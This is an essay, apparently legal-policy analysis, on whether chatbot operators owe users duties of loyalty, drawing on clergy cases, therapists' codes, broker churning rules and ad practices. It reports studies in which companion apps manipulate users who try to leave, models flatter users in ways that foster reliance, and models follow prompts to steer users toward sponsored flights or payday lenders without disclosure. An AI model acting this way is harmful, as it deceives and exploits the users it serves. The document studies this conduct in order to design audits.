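Other courts have rejected loyalty claims against clergy for the same reason they reject malpractice claims. In the New York Appellate Division's *Wende C. v United Methodist Church, N.Y. W. Area* (2004), a couple sued a pastor over his affair with the wife, which they said took place while he was counseling them. The majority saw no meaningful difference between a loyalty claim and a malpractice claim. It reasoned that the pastor had no state license, so only his religious office made him a counselor, and the court could not say how he had betrayed that office without deciding what his religion required of him. The majority cited similar decisions from Utah and Nebraska. Two judges dissented in part, arguing that a court can decide whether someone abused another person's trust without considering credentials or doctrine.

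New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has since rejected such a claim on grounds unrelated to religion. In *Marmelstein v Kehillat New Hempstead* (2008), a woman alleged that her rabbi, who advised her on personal, legal and financial problems, had persuaded her to have a sexual relationship with him by telling her it was a form of therapy that would help her find a husband.

The court was willing to assume that religious freedom did not bar the claim, but it required facts showing that the rabbi had control and dominance over the plaintiff, and that she had become "uniquely vulnerable and incapable of self-protection." Holding himself out as a counselor and acting as one was not enough. In the court's view, she had shown that he deceived her, but not that she had lost the capacity to judge her own interests. The court applied the same test to a priest's formal counseling in *Doe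 v. Roman Catholic Diocese of Rochester*.

### From clergy to software

The Colorado and New Jersey courts did not require a license or a fee, so a chatbot operator can't escape a duty of loyalty just because its software is unlicensed and free. The religious-freedom cases don't help the operator either, except perhaps when the operator is a church. Much of the reasoning in *Nally* also applies poorly to a chatbot company, because the California judges wanted to protect voluntary, noncommercial help.

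Even clergy may have to meet professional standards when their counseling is secular. The psychiatrists Young and Griffith describe *Sanders v. Casa View Baptist Church* (1998), in which a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a church counselor's work was essentially secular. The plaintiff recovered damages for marriage-counseling malpractice and breach of fiduciary duty.

These cases give only limited support to a claim against an operator. The plaintiffs who won alleged sexual exploitation, which is plainly not good counseling. A closer parallel to an engagement target would be a pastor who prolonged a parishioner's counseling to keep her in the congregation, and none of these courts had to decide whether that is disloyal. A pastor also chooses to take on a particular person, whereas a chatbot answers anyone who writes to it. The New York test would be as hard to meet against a company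 as against a rabbi.

### Whether design can be an undertaking

An operator rarely promises any particular user that it will put her interests first. Lange argues that an operator can still make that commitment through the chatbot's design. An assistant built for advice, companionship or support seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user, which encourages her to rely on the operator's continuing judgment in running it. The operator also sets the terms of the relationship and can change them on its own, which a doctor or a teacher cannot do.

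Lange holds that the strength of the undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much disclosure and personalization it invites, and how long its designers intend people to use it. An operator either is a fiduciary or is not. If it is, it owes the same duties as any other fiduciary, but those duties become more demanding as the undertaking gets stronger.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) gives more weight to human-likeness, arguing that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities if it designs a chatbot to act like a human adviser, with signals of understanding and competence. Erickson acknowledges that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to chatbots, but proposes it as a principle for designers and a basis for future law. Both arguments are narrower than the older proposal to treat digital platforms in general as information fiduciaries.

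Human-likeness alone is a poor test of whether a system owes its user a duty of loyalty. A car's navigation system could apologize warmly for wrong turns without becoming anyone's adviser. A retiree may depend for his income on a curt program that picks his investments, and he may be unable to check its choices. Lange's factors are better because they concern what the user has at stake.

Still, Lange moves too quickly from a design that expresses concern to a commitment to act on it. The British car dealers could tell customers they would recommend the best finance without becoming fiduciaries. The best reply is that a car buyer knows the dealer is selling him something, while the user of a companion chatbot sees no sale in the conversation, even if some users suspect the chatbot is designed to keep them talking. A caring manner is therefore some evidence of an undertaking, and stronger evidence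 when the operator's own interest is hard to see.

### Tools and disclaimers

Erickson argues that chatbots guide people through many parts of their lives and simulate an adviser's role, in response to the objection that a chatbot is only a tool, like a stove, and so owes no loyalty. Erickson adds that the duty can instead fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot.

The point about companies is the stronger of the two. A newsletter can't be loyal either, and in *Capital Gains* the duty belonged to its publisher. An organization can also owe loyalty because of the facts of a relationship. In *Moses v. Diocese of Colorado* (1993), a jury found that a bishop and his diocese had breached fiduciary duties of their own to a woman whose priest had a sexual relationship with her while counseling her. According to Church Law & Tax, the state's supreme court agreed because the bishop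 and diocese had done nothing to help her.

The objection that a chatbot is only a tool succeeds whenever the operator has undertaken only to supply a product that works. A stove maker owes its customers a duty of care, and it isn't obvious why a chatbot maker should owe them more. A stove maker has little control over a stove after selling it, while an operator can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who relies on it. But a streaming service has that kind of control too, so control alone doesn't seem enough to create a duty of loyalty.

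Operators can also point to terms of service that say the chatbot does not give professional advice. Lange, relying on the legal scholars Deborah DeMott and Tamar Frankel, answers that fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking made through conduct even when a contract disavows it. Disclaimers can still matter, though, because reliance has to be reasonable, and a clear warning at the right moment can make it unreasonable.

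The justices in *Nally* disagreed over much the same kind of evidence. The majority quoted the senior pastor's testimony that the church had no professional counseling ministry: "We aren't paid for that, and we don't solicit that." The two justices who thought the church owed a duty looked instead at its guide for counselors and at the pastors' own claims of competence. For a chatbot, the equivalent question is whether a disclaimer the user accepted at sign-up outweighs months of replies. The disclaimer should carry more weight if the chatbot acts consistently with it, for instance by declining to offer a diagnosis.

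### Four cases

A user who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact has no claim to loyalty under any of the tests above. The operator has not undertaken to look after him, and he could have asked a pharmacist. A wrong answer could still hurt him badly, and the operator may have failed in its duty of care if it never tested for such mistakes.

It is less clear whether a coding assistant owes its user a duty of loyalty. A programmer may use one every day for months and let it build up a detailed picture of her project. Lange counts productivity tools in regular use among the systems that can create fiduciary duties. That seems too broad, because the programmer can run the code, read it, or ask a colleague to review it. A beginner who can't read the code is more vulnerable, but he mainly needs the assistant to be competent, which falls under the duty of care rather than the duty of loyalty.

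The courts' definitions suggest a narrower rule. In Colorado, a fiduciary's duty covers "matters connected with the undertaking," and New Jersey limits it to the scope of the relationship. The operator of a general assistant could then owe the programmer loyalty when she asks about her marriage but not about her code. The operator could often distinguish such questions, at least roughly, with an automated classifier like the one Anthropic used.

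The operator of a companion app used for months has made a stronger undertaking. Suppose the woman who talks every night about her marriage uses such an app. She trusts it and seeks its counsel, which is most of what F.G. had to prove in New Jersey, although a court would first have to accept that a company can take someone on for counseling through software. The operator could answer that it offered companionship, not advice. Lange cites an argument that friendship itself creates fiduciary duties, but courts rarely treat friends as fiduciaries.

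A companion chatbot user who claimed a fiduciary relationship in New York would probably lose. In *Marmelstein*, a rabbi allegedly told a woman that she was his "favorite" and that he would "be there" for all her needs, and the court still found no fiduciary relationship. Companion chatbots talk in a similar way. A user would have a better chance if she were in an acute crisis or so dependent on the chatbot that she could no longer judge her own interests.

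A persona called "Therapist" that claims to have a license comes closest to an express undertaking. The California court left open the possibility of claims against unlicensed counselors who "hold themselves out as professionals." Colorado's exemption for clergy did not cover a minister who used a title such as "psychologist" without a license. The operator might reply that the persona carried a label saying everything it said was fiction. That defense is fair against someone who came for role-play, but much weaker against someone who came for help and was told by the persona that it was a licensed counselor.

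The operator might also argue that another user wrote the persona. But Lange assigns the duties to whoever controls the system, and the operator controls the underlying model and decides whether the persona stays available. After 40 million conversations, it could hardly claim to be unaware of the persona. Even so, it might owe no duty of loyalty in New York, where the rabbi did not become a fiduciary by holding himself out as a counselor.

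## Dependence and the duty to end or refer

Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by it. Before stopping, they must normally discuss the ending with the client and suggest other providers. This duty conflicts directly with a target for retaining users.

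### Rules on ending and referral

The American Counseling Association (ACA) used the same three grounds in its draft of a new code, which it planned to finish in fall 2026. Under NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, social workers must end services that a client no longer requires or that no longer serve his needs or interests. It also has a referral rule that can apply much earlier. Social workers should refer a client when he needs someone else's expertise, or when they believe they are not making reasonable progress with him and he needs other services.

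Under these rules, the counselor decides whether to end treatment or refer the client, and loses income by doing either. Souders, in *Ethics in Practice*, asks social workers how they can recognize when their reluctance to end therapy has more to do with their own needs than with the client's. A conscientious therapist can ask herself or a supervisor that question, but optimizing an assistant for retention includes no such check.

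Under the code of the American Association of Pastoral Counselors, members were to avoid exploiting clients' trust and dependency, and to try to arrange other professional help when they could not continue. When a pastor stops counseling a parishioner, she can stay in his congregation, an arrangement with no equivalent in therapists' codes. A chatbot could likewise stop acting as someone's nightly marriage counselor and still help her with recipes and tax forms.

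### Churning

Brokers don't have to end a relationship that is no longer useful, but they may not generate unnecessary trades. A broker who earns a commission on each trade gains when a customer trades more, whether or not the customer benefits. Chris Kelly, an enforcement official at FINRA, described excessive trading as trading "intended not to benefit the customer but to generate commissions for the broker." The complaint against engagement targets is similar, with return visits in place of commissions.

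FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) distinguishes churning, a fraud that requires proof of a guilty state of mind, from excessive trading, which requires no such proof. Regulators look at two ratios for both. The turnover rate is the total value of purchases in an account divided by the average amount invested. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 460-20C-170* defines the cost-to-equity ratio as total commissions and costs divided by the account's average net equity, which is its value minus any loans.

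Suppose a retiree has an average of $50,000 in her account and no loans. Over a year her broker persuades her to buy $350,000 of securities, selling one holding to pay for the next, and she pays $12,000 in commissions and other costs.

- Turnover rate: $350,000 ÷ $50,000 = 7
- Cost-to-equity ratio: $12,000 ÷ $50,000 = 24%

Her investments have to gain 24% before she breaks even. If they gain 10%, she ends the year $7,000 poorer.

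FINRA says a turnover rate of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, but neither figure is conclusive. Regulators have found a rate of 3.21 excessive for customers with conservative aims, and have accepted 9.6 for customers who wanted to speculate and could afford the losses. In June 2026 FINRA expelled the brokerage Reid & Rudiger, barred its two founders for churning, and suspended two supervisors who had failed to investigate the warning signs. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reported turnover rates of up to 17.33 and cost-to-equity ratios of up to 111%. At a ratio of 111%, a customer would have had to more than double her money in a year to break even.

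Part of the rule against excessive trading would also work well for chatbots. Under that rule, a series of trades can be excessive even if each trade alone would have suited the customer. Similarly, a year of nightly conversations about a marriage could harm someone even if no single reply was bad.

The other feature is that in 2018 FINRA's rule still applied only if the broker controlled the account, either formally or because the customer followed the broker's advice without being able to judge it. FINRA proposed to drop this condition, partly because it made customers admit, in effect, that they could not evaluate the advice. A chatbot rule that protected only users who could prove their own dependence would repeat the mistake.

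The measurement applies less well to chatbots. Usage logs could supply something like a turnover rate, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the cost-to-equity ratio. A user on a flat subscription pays nothing extra for one more night of use, though she may lose sleep, miss a conversation with her husband, or lose nothing at all.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audits how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract describes the farewells as real. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

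PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claims that the chatbot would suffer, hints that it had more to tell, and role-played physical restraint. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any of these tactics.

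The audit doesn't show that the operators trained their chatbots to cling. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive character in a romance may cling because the role calls for it. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its researchers had openly trained for longer conversations. But an operator that knows its characters cling and doesn't change them still benefits from the clinging. Flourish's result suggests that a companion app doesn't need it.

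The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, send a farewell from a short list, and receive one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
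| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The largest increase given in the abstract is 14 times, while these averages show increases of nearly 16 times in messages and about six times in time. The ratios are large mainly because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing more. An extra minute or so is a small imposition on any one person.

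Why people stayed matters more than how long they stayed. Enjoyment did not statistically explain the effect. Curiosity explained it in the group that received the hint, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages in all five manipulative groups. In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one participant who offered to come back after 8 p.m. after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm.

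In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic therefore doesn't depend on the long relationship of trust that a fiduciary claim requires, and a legislature could reasonably ban its use on all users.

Competition probably won't remove the hint, the tactic that held people longest. In a study, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the exchanges. Those who read about the grabbed arm or the plea to stay were more inclined to quit the app and warn others than those who read a neutral goodbye. People who read the hint found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit or complain.

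### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

The extra minute of use at each goodbye would matter more if heavy use left people worse off over months. Results from the largest trial so far are unclear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

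The table gives the estimated differences in final questionnaire scores, adjusted for starting scores. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Problematic use means compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs. text | Engaging voice vs. text | Personal topics vs. free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
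| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The three middle columns show differences between randomly assigned groups, which are tiny and mostly favorable. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. However, the engaging voice also led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Because the comparison holds daily time constant, it leaves out any harm from that longer use.

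The last column shows that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent, and socialized less. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may choose to talk longer. Claypool cites the trial as a sign that reliance on companions can worsen loneliness, but the correlation doesn't show that. Across all participants, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays and the season.

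Participants also spent little time with the chatbot, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Claypool puts average use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes a day, so the trial included nobody with the heavy use that most worries critics.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who already used companion chatbots, also complicates the case against long sessions. It found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness, but longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was in turn associated with loneliness. Among the user types in the survey, problematic use was highest in "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users." An operator could not determine a user's type from session length alone.

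Some studies report benefits. In a Harvard study that Claypool describes, 15-minute conversations with an AI companion over a week reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. That figure is self-reported and the survey had no comparison group, but a regulator would still have to weigh it before making such apps much harder to use.

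*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. A sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Despite the paper's title, willingness to return after a short exchange is much weaker than dependence. Still, the result fits the fear about the woman and her marriage fairly well, since less helpful advice could be what brought her back.

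### The duties restated for a chatbot

This evidence supports rules on how a chatbot behaves more strongly than limits on how long people use it. An operator that accepted counselors' duties would not let its chatbot press users to stay or pretend to be hurt when they leave. It would look for signs of harmful reliance and have the chatbot direct users to people who can help.

**Pressure to stay.** A regulator could repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues almost unchanged, using its own accounts and independent judges. It would need both new accounts and accounts with months of history, and it would have to test again after major updates. Even if none of 200 farewells drew a manipulative reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 15,000 manipulative replies a day on an app with a million daily goodbyes.

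An audit of farewells also misses most departures. In three sets of real conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, though more often in long ones. A regulator should therefore also examine notifications meant to bring users back after they leave without saying goodbye.

When a user tries to leave, a chatbot's hint that it has more to say is harder to judge than a message in which it pretends to grab the user's arm. "Before you go" may introduce a story that could wait until tomorrow, or a question about whether the user has somewhere safe to sleep. The tester can reply "What is it?" and see whether the chatbot's next message was worth staying for.

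The same audit would catch simulated hurt, such as "I need you," and testers could extend it to users who cancel a subscription or delete an account. Deciding how much simulated feeling to ban is harder. The psychologists and peer counselors who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues objected even to "I hear you," because it creates a false sense of connection. Banning all simulated feeling would abolish companion chatbots, but banning only simulated suffering when someone leaves would take away very little that users came for.

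**Harmful reliance.** An operator might look for signs drawn from the questionnaires in the OpenAI and MIT trial, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, a feeling of needing it, and compulsive use that harms the rest of the user's life. A regulator could create test accounts, half showing these signs and half showing heavy but harmless use, and count the operator's misses and false alarms.

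False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose 2% of a million users are harmfully reliant, and the detector finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 16,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly, so only about one flagged user in four has the problem. The response therefore has to be harmless to the other three, which rules out locking the account but allows a question about how things are going outside the chat. FINRA's ratios have a similar role, because a high turnover rate justifies a closer look at the customer's circumstances before anyone makes a judgment.

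The two justices in *Nally* who thought the church had a duty also thought that urging medical help was enough to meet it. A chatbot can do that. Testers could give it problems of varying seriousness and check whether it suggests suitable help, makes the first step easy and raises the subject again later. A tester could also tell the chatbot that she has found a couples counselor and see whether it supports the decision or criticizes the counselor.

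A referral needs a person to receive it, and there may not be one. According to Iftikhar and colleagues, the National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating.

### Adults who choose companionship

A 70-year-old widower might talk to a companion app for three hours every evening, know that it is software, and enjoy it more than television. It is hard to see why a regulator should stop him. Even NASW's code lets social workers limit a client's self-determination only when his actions pose a serious, foreseeable and imminent risk to himself or others, and three hours of conversation fall well short of that.

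This objection succeeds against compulsory time limits and forced endings for adults, especially since nobody has shown that long use makes people lonelier. It fails against a ban on pressuring people to stay, because the widower who says goodnight has also made a choice, and a chatbot that pleads with him works against it. The ban would have protected the autonomy of people who kept writing to Jessie while repeating that they wanted to leave.

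A duty to raise the subject of reliance falls somewhere in between. A chatbot that asks him once whether he has seen his daughter lately is doing no more than a friend might. Asking every evening would be nagging, and he should be able to turn the question off.

### Conversations without a treatment goal

A therapist can tell when therapy is complete because she and her client agreed on what it was for. Friendships and general assistants have no such end point, so Standard 10.10 can't apply to either without some substitute for the treatment plan.

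Investment accounts, like chatbot services, have no natural end, so regulators judge the pattern of trading against the customer's own aims and means. Operators could judge their chatbots in a similar way, against the aims that users often state, such as being asleep by eleven or getting over a breakup. If a user wants only company, there may be nothing to complete, and the duty to end services would not apply. The ban on farewell pressure would still apply, because it depends only on the user's expressed wish to leave.

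### Detection and surveillance

To notice that a user has stopped seeing friends, an operator has to analyze what he says about them. NASW tells social workers not to solicit private information without a compelling professional reason. The analysis is also risky because a system that can identify dependent users can be used to exploit them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained exploited receptive simulated users in this way.

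Operators already store and analyze these conversations, so for many products the added intrusion is smaller than it sounds. Still, keeping a lasting record that labels a person as dependent is more intrusive than having the chatbot respond within the conversation, which is enough to meet most of the duty. An operator that wants such a record should have to show why it needs one and keep it from the staff who set engagement targets. A farewell rule avoids the problem because the chatbot only has to detect the word "goodbye."

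### The harm of ending abruptly

People can grieve for a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika's users did so when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Many ChatGPT users protested when they lost GPT-4o. An operator that cut off its most dependent users to protect them could end up hurting them.

Under NASW's code, social workers should take reasonable steps to avoid abandoning clients who still need help, withdraw suddenly only in unusual circumstances, and give prompt notice when they expect services to end. A social worker who ends therapy badly risks a lawsuit or a complaint to the licensing board, according to NASW-CA, the association's California chapter. The equivalent for an operator would be to notify users before retiring a model or a character, give them time to save their conversations, and make the change gradually rather than overnight.

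An operator could abuse this argument, since the more dependent its users become, the stronger its case for keeping them. The codes prevent this by requiring therapists to work toward an ending while they continue to provide care. A chatbot does something similar when it encourages a user, over weeks, to take some of his troubles to his sister. A regulator could look for this kind of encouragement in the transcripts of long-running test accounts.

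One rule in the ACA's draft code should not carry over to chatbots. Under it, a counselor who lacks the competence to help a client suggests a referral and ends the relationship if the client declines. That makes sense when the client can find another counselor. A chatbot that stopped replying at two in the morning because a frightened user would not call a hotline might leave him with nobody to talk to.

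## Outside payments, self-dealing and the use of confidences

A counselor who keeps a client too long profits from the client's fees. She can also profit by taking money from a third party, selling the client something, or using what he has told her. The professions restrict all of these practices, though to different degrees, and chatbot companies can earn money in each of these ways.

### Payments from third parties

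Suppose a therapist refers a client to a rehabilitation clinic that pays her $500 for every patient she sends. The clinic may be excellent, but the client can't tell whether the therapist chose it for its treatment or for the $500. Standard 6.07 of the psychologists' code lets a psychologist split fees with another professional only for services, never for the referral itself. The counselors' 2014 code bans commissions and rebates for referrals, and the social workers' code has a similar ban.

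Financial rules allow much more. Many brokers live on commissions, and fund companies may pay the firms that sell their funds. Regulation Best Interest requires firms to disclose such conflicts and limit the temptation they create for individual brokers, but it bans only a few incentives outright, such as contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited time. An investment adviser may even sell a client shares from the adviser's own holdings, a form of self-dealing, if he explains this in writing and the client consents before the sale is complete. A pastor who took a fee for sending mourners to a particular funeral home would answer mainly to her denomination.

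The therapists' rules are about recommendations. If a clinic pays for both a poster in a therapist's waiting room and the therapist's recommendation, the poster is less troubling because clients know it is an advertisement. Chatbot advertising can likewise appear as a recognizable ad or as a recommendation.

### Ads beside the answer

ChatGPT's ads are meant to be separate from its answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear below replies with a label, they run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape or rank what the model writes. By default, the model can't see the ads. If several ads are eligible, OpenAI ranks them by relevance, advertisers' bids and other factors. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model works out what the user wants over several turns and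 runs the ad auctions. Advertisers can also supply "context hints," which OpenAI describes as guidance on the conversations where a product may be relevant.

OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, including mental health, personal health and politics, but it has allowed them near more topics since the launch. In April 2026 it stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In July SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, ran 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on 26% of them and on 29% of the healthcare prompts. These were shopping questions rather than confidences, so the figures don't show that OpenAI broke its rule.

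The case of the woman who talks about her marriage every night is less clear. She may never mention depression or a doctor, and OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics don't include marital trouble. Whether she sees an ad for a couples' retreat probably depends on how an automated system classifies her conversation that evening.

Other companies have made different choices. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI, except those about topics such as health, religion and politics, to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. Google put ads in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Perplexity, an AI search company,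 lets users buy products in its app but states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). That survey of official documents found no company that openly auctions ad space in generated text.

Separating ads from answers protects the answers from advertisers, but it does less about the operator's own interest. An operator that earns money from ads has a reason to release whichever version of its chatbot leads to more conversations about things to buy, even if no advertiser asks for this. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that it optimizes answers for helpfulness alone. Users have to take that on trust, as they do its promise not to optimize for time spent.

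### Models told to favor a sponsor

An operator could abandon the separation by adding a few lines to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models respond to such instructions. They told each model that it worked for a travel site with sponsorship deals, and encouraged but did not order it to favor the sponsors' flights. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price.

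Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose details suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poor. All four companies have since released newer models, so these percentages are a poor guide to how their current models would behave.

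The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. They then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Of the ten models shown, nine suggested the lenders in more than 60% of replies. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so the instruction doesn't make the harm inevitable. But when a user had asked to book a different flight and Claude brought up the sponsored one anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

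Telling a model to be loyal was not a reliable fix. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, both often recommended the sponsored flight more than before, in some cases over 90% of the time. A rule that only required operators to put a loyalty instruction in the system prompt could fail unnoticed unless someone also tested the replies.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two of the original OpenAI models. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. A traveler who suspects a sales pitch can easily ask for one, but it's hard to see what similar request would protect the woman seeking advice about her marriage.

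In the payday-loan test, a keyword search counted the two OpenAI models as promoting a lender in all 200 trials. The search would also have counted a reply that warned against payday loans. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure. Even if none of the 30 was an error, the true error rate could be about 10%.

### Whether people notice

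These experiments measured what models recommend, not whether people follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models.

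A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The last column below gives the average score.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
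| The chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but the arguing did. The rate was 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning, but this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the labeled group took part about two weeks after the unlabeled one.

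The models did much of their persuading by adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. Both were better predictors of a sponsored choice than praise for the sponsored book. An auditor who checked only whether a chatbot's claims about the sponsor were true would miss this. She would need to compare what the chatbot writes about the same product with and without a sponsor.

The stakes were small, since participants were choosing among books that cost up to $10. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were not necessarily worse, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as willing as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a few minutes. Nobody has tested whether confiding in a chatbot for months would make people easier to persuade or more suspicious, and Salvi and colleagues consider both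 possible.

The result still supports the therapists' distinction between a poster and a recommendation. Paid placement inside an answer is equivalent to the $500 referral fee, so a chatbot held to therapists' rules could not include it. Prosecutors treated a similar arrangement as a kickback when the records company Practice Fusion took a drugmaker's money to shape the prompts doctors saw.

### A second relationship with the client

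A therapist who sells a client a car has two roles, and the client may find it hard to haggle with someone who knows about his panic attacks. Standard 3.05 of the psychologists' code calls this a multiple relationship. It forbids the second role if it could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's work or risks exploiting or harming the client. Otherwise it allows the second role, which a therapist in a small town may be unable to avoid if, for example, she has to buy her bread from a client. Standard 3.08 also forbids psychologists to exploit people over whom they have authority.

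English courts developed a stricter rule for spiritual advisers through the doctrine of undue influence, which lets courts set aside gifts or bargains obtained through a relationship of trust. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and given its superior about £7,000 in money and railway stock. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. Although the superior had spent most of the gifts on the sisterhood's work and taken none for her own benefit, the Court of Appeal presumed undue influence from the relationship and the size of the gifts. But the majority held that Miss Allcard, who sued about six years after leaving, had waited too long.

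The presumption covers only gifts too large to explain by ordinary motives such as friendship or charity. When it applies, the recipient has to show that the giver acted freely, usually by showing that the giver had independent advice.

In-app purchases are the nearest equivalent on a companion app. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a man who spent $10,000 on them for a virtual girlfriend. That sum would call for an explanation under *Allcard* if a court first found that the operator held a position of influence over him, although he bought something rather than giving the money away. Most purchases cost only a few dollars, so the presumption would not apply to them individually. The rule against excessive trading is more useful here because it applies to the series as a whole.

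An offer can also exploit someone through its timing. Standard 5.06 of the psychologists' code prohibits uninvited in-person solicitation of people whose circumstances make them vulnerable to undue influence. Figueroa describes a test of Replika by the researcher Claire Boine, who had set the app to friendship mode. Within three minutes, the chatbot wrote that it missed her and offered a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly.

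An operator following Standard 5.06 could still advertise its subscription on a settings page, but it would not let the chatbot bring up the subscription, especially with a user in distress. A regulator could check this by running the same scripted conversations with calm and upset test users and comparing how often the chatbot offers the subscription to each group.

Usage limits are a harder case because they can put pressure on users without anyone intending it. ChatGPT's free plan lets people turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages. According to OpenAI, a user who reaches the limit may see a banner offering a paid plan or the return of the ads. This is a fair offer to someone halfway through a recipe, but it comes at a bad time for someone in serious distress. The operator could avoid the problem by letting that person finish the conversation first.

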